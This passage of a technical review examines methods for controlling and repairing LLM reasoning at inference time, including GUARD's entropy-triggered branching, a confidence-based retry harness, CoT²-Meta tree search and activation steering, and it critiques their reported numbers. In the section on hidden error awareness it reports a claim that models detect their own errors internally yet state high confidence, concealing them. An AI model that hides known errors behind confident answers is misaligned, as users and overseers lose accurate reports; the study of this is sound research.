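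The results for reasoning models fit this only loosely. A second pass still raised the GSM8K score of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 6.5 points and fixed nearly half of its errors. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained nothing, but Zhang had capped its traces at 1,024 tokens, and about half of its first attempts hit that limit, so the test doesn't show what a second pass does after a complete trace. Gemini 3 Pro improved on every task that Stav and colleagues gave it, though the gains were small except on the word game.

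The break-even rule is arithmetic, so it applies to models of any size, but the measured rates are harder to generalize from one model to another. On routine questions, the main difference for a stronger model is that it has less to gain from correcting itself. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, but they also make it more important that the model judges its own output well.

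## Does a controller that acts on uncertainty make answers more accurate?

In published tests it usually does, often by five to ten percentage points. It is harder to say why, because a controller that reacts to doubt usually makes the model write more as well. Let $A_1$ be the accuracy of one ordinary attempt, $A_c$ the accuracy with the controller, and $A_r$ the accuracy when the same extra computation goes to randomly chosen steps or questions. Then

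$$A_c - A_1 = (A_r - A_1) + (A_c - A_r).$$

The difference $A_r - A_1$ is the gain from computation, and $A_c - A_r$ is the gain from control. Few researchers measure $A_r$, so one usually has to estimate the two gains from other comparisons.

### Where reasoning traces go wrong

A controller can act while the model is writing or after it finishes an attempt. GUARD, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), acts during writing. They designed it after studying where reasoning traces fail. For that study, they gave competition maths problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and split its traces into steps at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each step as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels.

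More than 85% of the failures began in the first 30% of the trace. The model then kept building plausible steps on the error, so wrong traces had a median of 14 steps, compared with 9 for right ones. The extra steps explain some of the early clustering, because an error in the fourth step comes 44% of the way through a 9-step trace but 29% of the way through a 14-step one. The breakdown of errors per trace is also consistent with a sample of just 62 traces, so the percentages are rough. Entropy averaged 1.09 in invalid steps and 0.39 in valid ones.

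To find out which failures were avoidable, Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid step and let the model continue several times with some randomness. At least one continuation reached the right answer in 21.4% of cases, and none did in 52.0%. In the other 26.5%, the model had already been right. Excluding those cases, about 29% of failures were recoverable in this way. A controller resampling from the same point would probably recover fewer, because the test used Gemini's labels to find the last valid step and the answer key to recognise success.

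### Branching at a spike in entropy

GUARD looks for the risky points using only next-token probabilities. It is close to a working version of the instability signal and regulated actuation in the Epistemic Control Loop. At the first token of each new step, it compares the token entropy with all the earlier entropies in the same trace, and intervenes if

$$H_t > Q_{0.9}(H_1,\dots,H_{t-1}),$$

where $Q_{0.9}$ is the value that 90% of the earlier entropies fall below. Because the threshold depends on the trace, a problem that makes the model uncertain throughout doesn't set off an alarm at every step.

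When the alarm goes off, the model writes three 200-token continuations from the same point. One is what it would have written anyway, another starts with "Wait," and the third starts with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest mean entropy, and the model continues from there.

GUARD also cuts off late hesitation. The model may write at most 10,000 tokens. After 8,000, GUARD opens no more branches, and if the model's next word is "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.

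In one of the paper's examples, a 7-billion-parameter model had to calculate the wavelength of light emitted when a hydrogen atom drops from its 100th energy level to its 99th. Without GUARD, the model correctly calculated 4.49 cm but rejected it as too long for an atom to emit, then searched for a nonexistent mistake until it ran out of tokens. With GUARD, the entropy spiked just after the result, and GUARD selected the "Wait," branch. The model then made a rough estimate, which confirmed that the wavelength should be that long, and kept its correct answer.

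Token entropy is a crude trigger because it also reflects harmless choices of wording, such as whether a new step begins with "So" or "Now". Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether branching at randomly chosen steps would work as well, so $A_r$ is unknown.

### Longer traces and majority votes

Budget forcing and self-consistency are useful comparisons for an uncertainty-based controller because they use extra computation without relying on any signal of uncertainty. Budget forcing, which became known through the model s1, adds "Wait" when a model is about to end its reasoning early, so that it continues. Self-consistency has the model solve the same problem several times with some randomness and takes the most common final answer.

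Voting strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. With two possible answers and independent attempts, a majority of five is right 68% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. On open questions, wrong answers are often scattered over many values, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. In *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), a vote over six samples got 64.9% of mixed reasoning problems right, compared with 56.2% when the model always picked its most probable token.

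Zhu and colleagues compared GUARD with both methods on eight sets of maths, science and coding problems. The table gives average accuracy, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets. Chain of Draft is a prompt that asks the model to keep its working brief.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 36.2% (6,600) | 51.3% (6,000) | 61.8% (6,600) |
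| Budget forcing | 38.0% (7,200) | 53.3% (6,800) | 60.2% (7,300) |
| Chain of Draft | 38.3% (6,100) | 54.2% (4,900) | 65.7% (5,000) |
| Vote over four attempts | 42.6% (24,400) | 53.4% (21,800) | 63.1% (21,800) |
| GUARD | 45.0% (7,300) | 59.8% (6,700) | 71.3% (7,500) |

GUARD scored 6.5 to 11.1 points higher than budget forcing, which used about as many tokens. GUARD also beat a vote that used about three times as many tokens. It helped models with other kinds of training too. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 19.6% to 26.7% on five sets of maths problems, while a vote over four attempts reached 21.1%. A small model specialised in maths rose from 45.4% to 51.2% on the original eight sets, and its coding score rose from 17% to 32%.

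Some details of the comparison are questionable. GUARD's published algorithm adds 200 tokens to its running count at each intervention, although the three branches together contain 600. If the averages in the table use that count, they leave out the tokens in the discarded branches. The paper also gives a sampling temperature of zero for its main experiments, which should make the four attempts nearly identical and a vote over them pointless. The voting scores differ from the ordinary ones, so there must have been some randomness, but voting may still be a weak baseline. Another baseline, Entro-duction, has the same eight scores for the 7B model as for the 32B model, which looks like a copying mistake.

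*Active Inference Control* reports a similar improvement over budget forcing. Its controller is a small trained classifier that reads the model's internal representations after each step and decides whether to continue, stop or intervene.

### How much does GUARD owe to its cut-off?

Most of GUARD's gain appeared only when it forced hesitant traces to finish as well as branching at entropy spikes. On the 7B model, an ordinary attempt scored 51.3% and full GUARD scored 59.8%. Without the late cut-off that forces traces to finish, GUARD scored 53.0% and used 7,900 tokens. Branching alone therefore added only 1.7 points, slightly less than budget forcing, which used fewer tokens.

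The limit of 10,000 tokens probably explains much of this. On AIME 2024, a hard school competition, the 7B model's ordinary traces averaged 8,400 tokens, so many must have come close to the limit or reached it. A trace that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong, so any method that makes the model finish in time will raise accuracy. Chain of Draft fits this explanation, since it raised QwQ-32B's score by 3.9 points while using about a quarter fewer tokens.

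Branching may still help. Branches lengthen the trace and push more problems over the limit, so the cut-off may be recovering gains from branching that the limit had hidden. Separating the two effects would require a run with the cut-off alone and another with a much higher limit.

The size of the gain also depends on how the problems are weighted. The average gives each of the eight sets equal weight, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. GUARD solved eight more of these than the ordinary 7B model did, which accounts for 3.3 of the 8.5 points. If every problem counts equally, the gain is about 5 points. Moving the trigger from the 90th percentile also shrinks the gain, with averages of 58.0% at the 85th percentile and 54.8% at the 95th. Zhu and colleagues report these trials on the same eight sets as the main result, so if they used the trials to choose the settings, the main result somewhat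 overstates the gain.

### Deciding whether to try again

The metacognitive harness of Cao and colleagues, published in May 2026, leaves each attempt alone and decides afterwards whether the model should make another. It works in five stages:

1. Before solving, the model states how likely it is to know the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt forbids any calculation at this point.
2. The model solves the problem, states its confidence in the answer and gives a reason for that confidence.
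3. A classifier takes the two numbers and estimates whether the answer is right. If the estimate is high enough, the harness returns the answer.
4. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four attempts in all. It sees its earlier answers, their confidence scores and the reasons for them, but not the earlier reasoning, and the prompt tells it to use a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a model picks one of them. This judge sees the reasoning and the answers in random order, without the confidence scores, and may not write an answer of its own.

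The classifier is a support vector machine that separates right answers from wrong ones using the two confidence scores. Cao and colleagues fitted it on 100 problems not used in the main tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, confidence after solving predicted correctness on those 100 problems with an AUROC of 0.745, and the two scores together reached 0.757.

Both numbers can still matter in individual cases. On an easy coding problem about which hand someone is raising, Sonnet's confidence was 0.30 before solving and 0.99 afterwards, so the harness stopped after one attempt. On a question about the Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat, its confidence was 0.30 before and 0.18 afterwards. Four attempts produced four different provinces. A majority vote would have tied, but the judge picked the correct province, Nam Dinh.

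Over 1,859 questions, the harness raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on expert-level questions, from 74.3% to 84.3% on coding, and from 36.1% to 41.1% on questions about images. Most of the coding gain came from hard problems, where accuracy rose from 55.0% to 74.6%. On easy problems, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.7%, a difference of only one or two problems. The break-even rule predicts little gain there, since right first answers outnumbered wrong ones by about 21 to 1.

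### The price of an extra right answer

Cao and colleagues also ran four other methods on the same questions. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its first solution and revises it if necessary. The final column of the table shows each method's extra cost divided by its gain in accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question | Extra cost per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | $0.29 | – |
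| Self-Refine | 52.4% | $0.45 | $4 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | $0.67 | $12 |
| Four attempts, a reward model picks one | 49.8% | $1.32 | $69 |
| Four attempts, a language model combines them | 53.7% | $1.42 | $21 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | $0.78 | $6 |

The harness was the most accurate method and cost little more than half as much as the two methods that always made four attempts. Self-Refine cost less per extra right answer, but its gain in accuracy was less than half the harness's. Small differences in cost are weak evidence here, because on the expert-level questions Self-Refine cost $0.41 per question, less than the $0.50 for the single attempt it is supposed to start from.

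The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain is due to control. Making four attempts at every question gained only about 5 points, so making an average of 2.4 attempts without guidance should have gained less. The harness averaged 2.4 attempts per question and gained 8.6 points, so at least 3 points seem to come from something other than the number of attempts.

But the decision to retry is only one possible explanation for those points. The harness's retries also used more information, because the model had access to the difficulties it had met in earlier attempts. In addition, the harness's judge had to pick an existing attempt, while the rival method let a model write the final answer itself. Cao and colleagues say that a model allowed to do this tends to solve the problem again and get it wrong. This may have mattered most on the image questions, which account for about three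 fifths of the harness's lead over that method. For 47.3% of those questions, at least one of the four independent attempts was right, but the combined answer was right for only 36.5%.

In the direct test on 100 questions, guided retries beat random ones by only 1.3 points, or about one question. Cao and colleagues did not run random retries on the full set of 1,859. Until someone does, the harness results are good evidence that a controlled system can beat a fixed number of attempts, but weak evidence about how much the confidence signal contributes.

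There is also little evidence that it would work on other models. Cao and colleagues examined nine models, and only Sonnet 4.6 passed all their tests for useful confidence. It is also the only model they ran the complete harness on.

### Searching a tree of reasoning steps

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoT²-Meta*, give the controller more to do. The model writes alternative next steps, which form a tree, and a separate call to the same model scores every step between 0 and 1 on whether it stays on the problem ($m$), whether it is logical ($l$) and whether it corrects an earlier mistake ($f$). The score of a step is

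$$r = 0.2\,m + 0.5\,l + 0.3\,f.$$

The value of a branch is $v = 0.6\,\bar r + 0.4\,c$, where $\bar r$ is the average score of its steps and $c$ is the model's confidence in the branch as a whole. The controller drops branches with a value below 0.35 and stops when one reaches 0.90. If a promising branch has a step that scores below 0.5, the model rewrites everything from that step on. The controller can also abstain if no branch is good enough.

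Taken literally, these numbers mean that the search never stops early, even when it finds a flawless solution. Such a solution has no earlier mistakes to correct, so $f$ is 0 and each step scores at most 0.7. With full confidence, the branch is worth only $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82$. The scoring model may give higher scores than the definition allows, but the system used an average of 15.2 of its 16 permitted calls. It seems to save computation mainly by dropping weak branches, since removing this ability raised average use from 5,280 to 9,850 tokens per problem.

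Ma and colleagues allowed every multi-attempt method the same 16 calls, including those for scoring and control. On 500 problems from the MATH collection, CoT²-Meta got 77.1% right using 5,280 tokens per problem, while a vote over 16 attempts got 62.1% using 9,472. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its main table gives 92.8% for CoT²-Meta and 84.2% for the vote, on the same collection and with the same number of calls. A single attempt scores 50.2% in one table and 78.5% in another, with an average of 1,929 tokens in both. CoT²-Meta beats voting in both sets of results, which is some evidence in its favor, but its lead is 15 points in one and 8.6 in the other.

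### Instructions to monitor oneself

The easiest controller to add is a paragraph of instructions in the prompt. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) told models to plan their solution, monitor their reasoning as they carried out the plan, and evaluate the result. The three phases come from the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their own learning.

On GSM8K, these instructions lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 80.7% to 69.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3 8B, which writes a reasoning trace by default, stayed at about 91.7%. Elenjical and colleagues used CorrectBench to test whether models can find and correct mistakes. There, the instructions raised Llama's score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but asking it to think step by step raised it to 75.0%. The paper doesn't report token counts, so the prompts can't be compared at equal token use, though a prompt that makes the model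 write more and lowers its accuracy is worse whatever the exact counts.

Volunteers who compared Qwen's answers found the self-monitoring ones more trustworthy in 84% of the comparisons that were not ties. In the sample, the self-monitoring answers contained 24 errors, 12 of which led to a successful correction, while answers from ordinary step-by-step reasoning contained 43, 7 of which did. But the difference in error rates was not statistically significant. Visible self-monitoring seems to increase trust more than accuracy, which is a problem if people rely on it to decide when to check an answer themselves.

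Elenjical and colleagues also tried applying the instructions selectively. The same model first labelled each question as needing fast or slow thinking, and only the slow ones got the instructions. With this routing, Llama's score on CorrectBench fell from 68.1% to 57.3%, apparently because the model took short questions to be easy. Its GSM8K score stayed at exactly 69.55%, so it must have labelled nearly all of those problems as slow and still applied the instructions that were lowering its accuracy. The harness of Cao and colleagues also asks for a judgement before solving, but it asks again once there is an answer to assess.

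### When the least uncertain branch is wrong

GUARD has to choose between branches without access to the correct answer, and it treats low entropy as a sign of sound reasoning. A puzzle from the paper illustrates the risk that a wrong branch could also have low entropy. In the puzzle, 100 kg of potatoes that are 99% water dry until they are 98% water, and the task is to find their new weight. The answer is 50 kg, not the tempting 99 kg, because the 1 kg of dry matter now makes up 2% of the total.

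If entropy does not spike when the model subtracts one per cent, GUARD never intervenes. Suppose it does spike, perhaps because of wording, and GUARD opens the three branches. The ordinary continuation restates 99 kg in predictable words, with a mean entropy of 0.2. The branch that begins "Let me reconsider:" tries different ways of setting up the problem and finds the dry matter, with a mean entropy of 0.5. GUARD keeps the 99 kg answer because its rule favours predictable text, and a model repeating its own conclusion is very predictable. Because the trigger and the choice of branch both depend on entropy, an error that does not set off the trigger is also likely to survive the choice.

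A signal with a high AUROC across questions may mostly reflect how hard the questions are, which doesn't help in choosing between branches of the same question. Cao and colleagues found that Sonnet's stated confidence varied more than five times as much between questions as between attempts at the same question. Always taking the most confident of four attempts gave 44.0% accuracy, no better than a single attempt, although one of the four was right for 53% of the questions. For this reason, they don't give the confidence scores to their judge.

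Zhu and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.39 for valid steps and 1.09 for invalid ones, which suggests that low entropy was a reasonable guide for a small model on competition maths. But those averages mix easy problems with hard ones, and GUARD was not tested with branches picked at random.

Scoring the content of each step reduces the dependence on confidence but doesn't remove it, because the same model does the scoring. Ma and colleagues sorted the 115 problems that CoT²-Meta failed on. In 16 of them, the system generated a correct solution but ranked a wrong one above it. In one example, it ranked a fluent but flawed derivation above a simpler, correct one. In another 67, none of the methods with the same budget found the answer, so a better rule for choosing between branches would not have helped.

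## Can reasoning be repaired by editing a model's internal activity?

Editing a model's hidden states can change how it reasons, but it has rarely fixed many wrong answers without help from a better-trained model or the answer key. Changing a behaviour such as backtracking, timing it well, and correcting the answer are three separate aims. A model can backtrack when nothing is wrong, or backtrack at the right moment and then repeat its mistake. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from treating these aims as one.

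### Steering and patching

Steering pushes a hidden state $h$ in a chosen direction $v$ while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way. The usual choice of $v$ is a difference of means. Researchers collect hidden states from text that shows some behaviour ($D_+$) and from text that doesn't, or from text in general ($D_-$), and subtract one average from the other:

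$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{h\in D_+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{h\in D_-} h.$$

If $D_+$ contains states from moments when the model backtracks, adding $v$ makes other states more like those.

Activation patching copies a state from one run of a model into another. At a chosen layer and token, the researcher replaces the state $h_A$ from run A with the state $h_B$ from run B, or blends the two:

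$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_A + \alpha\,h_B.$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 fully replaces run A's state with run B's. If run A then ends with run B's answer, the copied state probably contains information that affects the answer. The experiment that restored the newline state in Gemma 3 worked this way.

Both methods can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that perfectly distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive tasks. The tasks' format explained all of its success, and interventions on the hidden states showed no link between what the probe detected and how the model reasoned.

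### Predicting wrong solutions

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's own error signal can help repair its reasoning. The researchers first trained a probe on the last hidden state from each of 100 written solutions to competition maths problems, to predict which solutions had the wrong answer. On 200 other problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5 3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models of up to 8 billion parameters.

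The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen2.5 72B, but that score comes from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained on four fifths of the 100 problems and tested on the rest. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the AUROC fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on new problems, so the 72B score may also be too high.

Qwen2.5 3B's hidden state after the first written step predicted, with an AUROC of 0.79, whether its final answer would be wrong. A classifier using the text of that step scored 0.59. Stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors and conceal them. They also report that the first step gives 98% of the full trace's performance, but that percentage is based on a full-trace AUROC of 0.80 from a test on 89 problems. With the 0.95 they report elsewhere for the same model,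 the percentage would be 83%.

How much better hidden states predict correctness than text does also depends on the quality of the text classifier. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier using eleven simple features of the full text, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78. The hidden-state probe reached 0.81.

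Part of the signal reflects how hard a problem is. When models attempted the same problem several times, Yuan and colleagues' error scores were 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong attempts than for right ones in three models. If the scores follow normal distributions, this corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 to 0.69. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 14B and slightly reversed for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, though only 14 of that model's problems had both right and wrong attempts. Probes trained on maths were also close to chance on school science questions, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55.

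### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways to make two Qwen2.5 models more accurate. For steering, they subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. For selection, they generated several solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. For revision, they asked the model to review its answer. For patching, they used problems that a model solved on only some attempts, and copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt.

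The table gives accuracy before and after each change. For selection and voting, the "before" figure is the accuracy of picking one of the 12 solutions at random.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at strength 2 | 53% → 55% | 60% → 62% |
| Steering at strength 8 | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Lowest error score of 12 solutions | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Majority vote over 12 solutions | 56% → 75% | 72% → 75% |
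| Revising every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Revising only the wrong answers | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Patching, full replacement | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Patching, half-and-half blend | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
| Subtracting the error direction on the patching problems | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal an error but can't correct it. One of their examples shows why this is plausible. A model must calculate how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly gets 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The probe gives this solution an error score of 0.93, but lowering the score does not supply the fact that a week has seven days.

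### Does this rule out a causal role?

Selection and revision don't edit hidden states, so their failures can't show whether the signal is causal. Selection failed because the probe is poor at telling apart attempts at the same problem. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of problems with the 3B model and 91% with the 7B model. Revision failed even with perfect error detection. When the 3B model revised only its wrong answers, it fixed about one in 40, which raised accuracy by one point.

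The largest gain in the table from using the error signal came from an edit that subtracted the error direction on the patching problems, raising the 7B model's score from 33% to 47%. All of that model's patching scores are consistent with a test of just 15 problems, which would mean it went from five right answers to seven. Two extra answers could easily be chance, but such a small test can't rule out a useful effect either. In the main steering test, the 7B model did best at the highest strength the researchers tried. Even if that test used all 200 evaluation problems, each score would have a margin of error of about seven points. Subhnil and colleagues summarise the result by saying that steering does not raise accuracy consistently, which fits the numbers better than "not causal" does.

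The steering formula was also a questionable test. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the formula is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

Steering changes the amount of $h$ along $\hat w$ from $h\cdot\hat w$ to $(1-\alpha)(h\cdot\hat w)$. Suppose this amount is usually 9 in right solutions and 11 in wrong ones. A strength $\alpha$ of 1 sets both to 0, and a strength of 2 sets them to −9 and −11. A repair would move the wrong solutions from 11 to 9 and leave the right ones alone. Subtracting the overall average of 10 beforehand would not help, because the amounts would then be −1 and 1, and a strength of 2 would swap them, making right solutions look wrong. The simplified code that Yuan and colleagues published centres the hidden states for the probe but not for steering.

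A probe's weights may not point from right solutions towards wrong ones. For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers. The first is higher by 1 in wrong solutions but also contains random noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are 1 and −1. Steering along those weights changes both numbers, although only the first differs on average between right and wrong solutions.

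Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured this mismatch in similar probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The cosine between a probe's weights and the difference of means was typically 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

Patching has the opposite weakness, because it changes too much. A hidden state carries information about the current word, the results so far and any error signal, and two solutions rarely line up word for word. In the 3B model, 35% of answers were right after full replacement, and none were right after a half-and-half blend. The blend probably created states from which the model couldn't continue sensibly, so its failure is weak evidence about the error signal.

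How often a model's hidden states are edited can matter as much as what the edit inserts. Mehrafarin and Konstas turned one hidden state towards a helpful direction just before the model began to write, and accuracy rose from 46% to 80% for Llama and from 52% to 82% for Qwen. When they did this at every token, accuracy fell to 6% for both models. Yuan and colleagues' method could therefore have failed even with a useful signal if they patched throughout the solution.

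### Steering only when failure is likely

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaRAS, a method that avoids several of these problems. AdaRAS compares each neuron's average activity in right and wrong solutions to the same problems. It then selects the 50 neurons with the largest difference, considering only those whose average is positive in one group and negative in the other. It steers these neurons only if a separate classifier predicts, from the model's activity on the question, that the model will fail.

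AdaRAS raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B from 48% to 61% on the 2024 AIME set, which is three more problems out of 23, and from 41% to 55% on the 2025 set, which is three more out of 22. When neurons were chosen by probe weights instead, the model solved one problem fewer than it did without steering on the 2024 set and two more on the 2025 set. This supports the suspicion that probe weights are a poor guide for steering.

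AdaRAS raised accuracy on all ten maths and coding benchmarks, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Across the six maths benchmarks, it added 36 correct answers on 2,105 problems, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from compensating for a poor way of generating text, since the model always chose its most probable token in the main tests. With that method, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters gained 9 and 14 points on the two AIME benchmarks, but it gained only about one point on each with the random sampling that Qwen3's developers recommend.

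### Making a model backtrack

Steering works better when the aim is to change a behaviour, as when it made Gemma 3 abstain more or less often. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the parts of the models' reasoning traces that expressed uncertainty, tested an example, added outside knowledge or backtracked. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each behaviour, including those at the token just before it began, and subtracted the average over all the text.

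On 50 new tasks, adding the direction for backtracking or expressed uncertainty made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. The researchers measured how often each behaviour occurred, but not whether the answers improved. Making a model write "wait" after it has calculated 7,800 litres of milk gives it a chance to recheck the 30, but it may multiply by 30 again. Timing also matters, since doubt inserted after sound steps in Theron's experiment made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate.

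A change in behaviour can sometimes raise accuracy by itself. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), steering made Gemma 2 9B begin its solutions with "First", and the model solved 58.7% of GSM8K problems. Prompting the model by hand gave about the same accuracy, and showing it eight worked examples gave much higher accuracy.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where the backtracking direction comes from. They ran the same reasoning traces through Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it by distillation. They then calculated a direction from each model's hidden states, using tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

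Steering the reasoning model with the base model's direction made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as effectively as steering it with its own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training therefore seems to have added a new response to something the base model already represented. A controller may fail to cause backtracking in a model without that training, even if the direction exists there.

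Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and they counted words instead of judging whether the backtracking was useful. Their direction was also a poor detector of backtracking, since it was present in much of the text where the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent where the model did. A direction that triggers a behaviour may therefore not be a reliable sign of it. Similarly, researchers can have a probe that predicts an error and still have no way to fix it.

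### Borrowing the timing from a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason better through steering alone. They sorted the sentences of a reasoning model into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning. For each category, they trained a direction that pushed the base model towards the next token the reasoning model would have written. The resulting hybrid works as follows:

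1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's hidden state and picks a category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's direction to the base model's hidden state, at a strength set by a small trained network, and the base model writes the token.

The researchers measured the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovered:

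$$\frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5 32B scored 61.1%, a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%, and the hybrid of the two scored 81.8%. The hybrid recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the other two models, or about 60%.

In the latest (2026) version of the paper, the average recovery is about 76% for four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's traces. The 11% fits the published results only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. Recovery may be higher with reinforcement learning because that training relies more on behaviours the base model already has. One of the four purely distilled models is the one Ward and colleagues studied.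 Its hybrid recovered essentially nothing, which fits their failure to make its base model backtrack.

The 76% is also an average of quite different results. The two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning recovered 83% to 107% of the gap on the two competition maths sets, but the smallest model's gap was less than ten points. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models had larger gaps and recovered 49% to 60% of them.

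Much of the effect depended on timing. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Steering at random positions recovered 28% in the larger pair and reduced accuracy below the base model's in the smaller one. Choosing the category at random recovered 20% to 28%, and steering in random directions made both base models worse.

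This is the strongest evidence that editing the hidden states of a frozen model can greatly improve its answers. The hybrid chooses between several directions and applies them at selected moments, unlike methods that subtract one error direction throughout a solution. But a trained reasoning model determines those moments. With the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, yet it had to run the reasoning model on every token to decide which ones. Anyone who has the reasoning model could use it directly and would usually get better answers. The hybrid therefore shows that a base model can reason better when another model determines when to steer it, but not that the base model could determine this itself.

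Subhnil and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states show when a wrong solution becomes unrecoverable. They resumed wrong solutions from many points to find the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. In solutions that became unrecoverable partway through, this step typically came 70% to 75% of the way in. Zhu and colleagues found that most errors began in the first 30% of the trace, although in a different model, so there may often be time to recover from an early error. However, no single probe that Subhnil and colleagues tested located the step where recovery became unlikely better than a rule based only on the solution's length. The step labels were noisy because they relied on at most 16 continuations per point, and this may have hidden some of what the probes could detect.

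### Edits that depend on the answer

The largest gains in accuracy came from edits that researchers built using the answer key. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems with a written trace. The researchers then copied one hidden state at a time from the trace into a run where the model had to answer without showing any steps. For more than 99% of problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, although the written traces got 11% to 15% of the problems wrong.

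But a typical problem had well over a thousand combinations of token and layer to try, and the researchers could tell which had worked only by checking the answer key. Some of the successes were also due to luck, since about a fifth of the patches still led to the right answer when the researchers replaced the successful states with random ones of the same size.

Mehrafarin and Konstas combined these patches into one direction for each question. They averaged the states that had led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then turned the model's last hidden state before the answer to point in that direction. Over 25 tasks, accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% when the models used written traces.

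Using the answer key to choose states may have selected for particular answers as well as for good reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, choosing the states that produce the right answer can amount to choosing the states that produce "yes". This explanation is less convincing for maths problems, where the steered models wrote out short calculations. On GSM8K, Llama used an average of 39 tokens, compared with 179 for a full trace.

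A direction averaged over all the questions in a task brought no improvement, even on the questions used to build it. Predicting each question's direction from the question alone did not help either. Subtracting a general error direction may have achieved so little mainly because the direction is the same for every problem, whereas the correction for the milk calculation has to involve the number of days in a week. A shared edit like AdaRAS may make careful reasoning slightly more likely. But to correct a particular mistake, a controller would probably need an edit that depends on the problem, and it would have to find that edit without knowing the answer.

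## How much of the gain comes from an outside check?

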